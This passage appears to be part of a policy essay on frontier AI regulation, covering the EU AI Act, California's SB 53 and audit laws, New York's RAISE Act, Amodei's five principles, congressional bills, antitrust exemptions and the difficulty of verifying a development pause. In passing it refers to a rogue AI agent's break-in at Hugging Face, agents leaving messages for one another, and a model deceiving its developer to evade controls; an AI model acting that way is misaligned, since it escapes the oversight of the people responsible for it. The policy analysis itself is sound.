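Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that by 1 September the Commission had sent information requests on safety, security, copyright and transparency to more than 30 AI companies. These requests are only the start of enforcement, so they are weak evidence of how willing the Commission is to impose a large fine.

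These rules apply to every developer that sells a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based, so the Act reduces the advantage of being careless. It may have less effect on models that are not for sale, such as the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and protect employees who report serious dangers. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is too little to deter a developer that would gain $100 million from an early release.

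Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California within 15 days, but the law defines the term narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and the break-in at Hugging Face caused neither. A model that deceives its developer to evade controls can also count, but only if the episode shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California's lawsuit over the break-in relies partly on public nuisance, a much older legal doctrine.

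Zvi doubts that required risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to get around them. He points out that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company can have good reasons for keeping two documents, but the state may not be able to enforce the one that guides the company's decisions.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, OpenAI suggested a similar national framework in June and named Illinois's SB 315 as a model.

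In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which create a framework for independent evaluations and audits of AI systems, according to The Standard's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents*. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) calls the result the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products. Such rules could make it harder for a company to satisfy the Accord with a lenient auditor, but auditors would still be limited to the tests that researchers have developed.

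### Amodei's five principles and the bills in Congress

Amodei's essay of 30 November proposes a federal law for developers at or near the frontier. Mynavi News summarises its five principles:

1. Developers would assess the risks of a new frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or auditors it licenses would test models, and the government could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
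3. Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators.
4. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models.
5. The government could block a model that reached a set level of capability without safeguards to match.

Such a law would address competition among American companies better than any measure now in force, because careful developers would no longer fall behind careless domestic rivals. The waiting period would also help with prediction.

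*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how long the wait would delay automation, using a model from the AI Futures Project, the AI forecasting group where Lifland works. In the model, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait like Anthropic's, kept up throughout, delays them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are middle values from very wide ranges.

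The estimate for the longer wait also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". If that meant 10% better on some measure, a developer could train five models, each 9% better than the last, and end up 54% ahead of where it started without waiting. A regulator could close this loophole by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed a wait.

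Some critics think even the longer wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) is especially scornful of the 14 days. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would lead to extremely capable AI, in which case Anthropic's 14-day waits would total only 84 days.

Lifland also disagrees with Amodei's fifth principle. He would rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research than block models whose safeguards fall short. A regulator can measure computing power, but judging whether safeguards match a model's abilities requires a science of risk assessment that is still immature. However, such a limit would also slow harmless research.

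OpenAI published its own statement the same day. Grande (2026) reports that leaders of both companies called for tighter guardrails and pointed to their own recent pauses. OpenAI's September proposals were more practical than its new call to limit how much smarter than people AI becomes. According to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*, the September proposals included common testing standards, independent assessment of frontier models, stronger cybersecurity and mandatory incident reports.

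*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills before Congress in early December. Each would create a Commerce Department regulator to oversee evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of any advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. All three are far from certain to pass, since Trump opposed federal legislation in September and House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive".

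### Letting rivals talk to each other

If no law sets the pace of AI development, developers could try to agree on a pace themselves. But American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hold back their next models for six months, customers would have fewer products to choose from and the companies would have less reason to cut prices.

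The companies could argue that they were protecting the public, but that argument has failed before. In the 1970s a society of American engineers banned its members from competing on price, claiming that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978. An AI pause differs in many ways, but the case would worry a company's lawyers.

Mills reports that Amodei has asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". In July 2026 Schiff and Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill that would let AI developers share information about threats without violating antitrust law. Its sponsors say that price-fixing would remain illegal. With such an exemption, a developer that saw its agents leaving messages for one another could warn its competitors with less legal risk. The bill would not clearly allow developers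 to agree to slow down, which the models of racing suggest they need most.

Altman says companies shouldn't wait for legislation or exemptions before strengthening their safeguards, according to Business Today's *No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness*. He is right about steps each company can take alone, such as hiring an auditor, but an agreement about pace requires more than one company.

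States can talk more freely. In September the White House took steps towards an incident reporting hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed. A prompt warning could protect people in the other country and keep its government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. But a hotline would not slow the AI race. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963 and went on building nuclear weapons for decades.

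### The measures against the four obstacles

The table shows how much each measure would help if developers or governments carried it out as written.

| Measure | Harm to people who never chose the system | Competition | Disagreement over uses | Limited prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Some help, through controls against hacking | Little, with no penalties | None | Some help, through monitoring and audits |
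| Embedded evaluators | Some help, if they can publish incidents | Some help, by showing what rivals do | None | Some help, but they need better tools |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Substantial for models on sale, less for internal ones | Substantial within the EU market | Little | Some help, through required testing |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Some help, through incident reports | Little, with small penalties | None | Some help, through disclosure |
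| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Indirect, through better audits | Little | None | Some help, through better audits |
| Amodei's five principles | Substantial | Substantial within the United States | None | Some help, through testing and time to study models |
| Antitrust exemption | Some help, through shared warnings | Little, unless it allows agreements on pace | None | Some help, through shared findings |
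| US–China incident channel | Some help, through warnings | Little | None | Little |

The column on uses is nearly empty, because these measures mostly concern accidents and dangerous abilities. A developer could pass every audit and still sell a model for surveillance that many people consider wrong. The EU bans some uses, but through a different part of the AI Act.

### A pause that nobody can verify

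Suppose five developers agree to pause work on making their models more capable for six months while continuing their safety work. With the payoffs of the stag hunt described earlier, each developer prefers pausing to racing only if it is more than two-thirds sure that all its rivals will pause too. If each of the four rivals is 90% likely to keep the agreement, the chance that all four will is 0.9^4, or about 66%. That is just below two-thirds, so the pause collapses even though every developer is fairly trustworthy.

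Inspectors might raise each developer's confidence that each rival will comply to 95%, which would make the chance that all four comply about 81%. But the inspectors would have to decide what counts as a breach. Training a model to follow instructions through a long task can make it both safer and a more capable agent. Inspectors can't reliably separate these effects by looking inside the model, so a developer could describe a wide range of training as safety work. The agreement addresses competition, but it fails because nobody can fully explain what training does to a model.

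Penalties would help only if inspectors could detect breaches. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a fine of more than 1 was enough to make going fast unprofitable, but that assumed the developer always paid it. If inspectors catch one breach in ten, the fine has to exceed 10.

A narrower pause is easier to verify but may achieve less. An evaluator with access to Anthropic's computers could probably confirm that the company had not begun pre-training its next frontier model. In Lifland's model, this six-week pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days because other research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

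### A test that the model outgrows

Suppose legislators require every frontier model to pass a cybersecurity test before release. The best current model can do tasks that take a human expert two hours, so the legislators choose a test with tasks of up to 16 hours to leave plenty of room for models to improve. The law takes two years to come into force.

Going from two hours to 16 takes three doublings. At AISI's November 2025 estimate of one doubling every eight months, models would reach the top of the test after 24 months, just as the law took effect. At its later estimate of 4.7 months, they would reach it after about 14 months, ten months before the law took effect. From then on, the test could show that models had passed the 16-hour mark, but not by how much.

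A mandatory test is meant to protect bystanders, but it can become obsolete before it protects anyone, because its designers have a limited ability to predict what it will need to cover. A developer whose model passed an obsolete test would still have complied with the law, and customers and courts might take the result as evidence that the model was safe. Competition would add to the problem, because a developer in a hurry has a reason to train its model for the required test and run no others.

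A better law would let an agency change the test without asking the legislature each time. OpenAI has asked for rules that "can evolve as the technology does", and Amodei would let an agency lengthen the waiting period. But this discretion also gives the agency more power to abuse.

### Would the rules protect the public or the leading companies?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. George Stigler argued in 1971 that established companies often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. Mills reports that Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, a smaller AI developer, makes this charge against calls for safety rules, which he argues would let "market-dominant" companies "define the rules and safety standards" for everyone.

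His concern is reasonable, because the cost of complying with a rule doesn't shrink in proportion to a company's size. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 20% for one that takes in $100 million.

OpenAI replies that federal rules should cover only the few companies building the most powerful models and should not restrict open models. Amodei's proposal has a similar limit. This answers the objection for most small companies, but not for a well-funded newcomer, which would come under the rules just as it began to threaten the leaders.

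The waiting period would be a particular problem for open-weight developers. Anyone could use their models for AI research as soon as they were published, so these developers could comply only by delaying publication for 60 to 90 days. That would put them at a disadvantage if closed rivals could sell their models immediately. But nobody can recall a published model, so a few months of study before publication is more valuable for an open-weight model than for a closed one.

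A rule that helps its supporters may also help the public, so whether OpenAI and Anthropic are sincere matters less than who else has a say in writing the rule. Gomez's objection applies more to the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning than it would to a law, since legislators can at least hear from Cohere before they vote.

### Would development move abroad?

A country that slows its own developers may only change where the most dangerous models come from. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says that leading American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If his waiting period delayed American developers by two to five months and China imposed no similar delay, it would use up a third to five-sixths of a six-month lead, or a sixth to five-twelfths of a 12-month lead.

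The public might also learn less about models developed elsewhere. Mills cites a finding by the research group Concordia AI that only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any release between July 2025 and June 2026.

Companies can't easily avoid regulation by moving. A developer that left California for Singapore would still have to follow the EU's AI Act to sell its models in Europe, and it would need new data centres and staff willing to move. Rivalry with China is a more serious objection to regulation than the risk of American companies leaving.

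Amodei would preserve the American lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips. Lifland doubts that any such lead would be long enough, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He therefore thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. They disagree mostly about how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. National rules could work if that takes a few extra months, but not if it takes a decade.

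### Who would restrain the regulator?

According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that the regulator is a single point of failure in Amodei's plan. He thinks Amodei has thought hard about how to control AI but not about how to control the officials who could shut it down.

The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic supports this objection. Judge Lin found that officials had punished the company for its public criticism, using a law that Congress wrote for a different purpose. If officials had held a general power to block releases, they could have blocked Claude and used a disappointing safety test as a pretext.

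Amodei addresses the problem briefly, calling for a "well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland doesn't think any process can avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is so weak. He still supports the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interest against their own.

Congress could reduce the danger by requiring the regulator to publish its reasons, decide by a deadline and defend its decisions in court. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst whom Zvi quotes, also wants a civilian agency to do the testing, mostly without classified material, so that the testing doesn't become an unofficial licensing system. Courts help, but they can be slow. Lin suspended the measures against Anthropic within weeks, but she didn't rule on most of the company's claims until August, and an AI developer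 can lose its lead during a five-month delay.

### Could a federal law weaken the states' rules?

In June OpenAI wanted Congress to pass a law that would override, or preempt, state laws on the same frontier risks. It also wanted the federal testing agency to recommend safeguards without being able to block a release. By September the company had endorsed four California bills, some of which it had previously opposed, and promised to keep supporting state laws until Congress acted.

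Supporters of preemption argue that a developer shouldn't have to follow 50 different sets of rules. Some differences between states are easy to manage. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours can satisfy both New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline, provided its reports include all the information either state requires. Direct conflicts would be harder to manage, for example if one state required a company to publish information that another required it to keep secret.

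Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum standard that states could exceed in most areas. He would also keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had followed the rules. None of the three bills Hashim and colleagues describe would preempt stronger state laws. An earlier draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, drew complaints about its preemption measures.

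Preemption is most dangerous if the federal law is weak. If Congress turned the Accord into law without adding penalties and barred the states from regulating the same risks, California could no longer enforce SB 53, nor could New York enforce the RAISE Act. The public would then have less protection than if Congress had done nothing.
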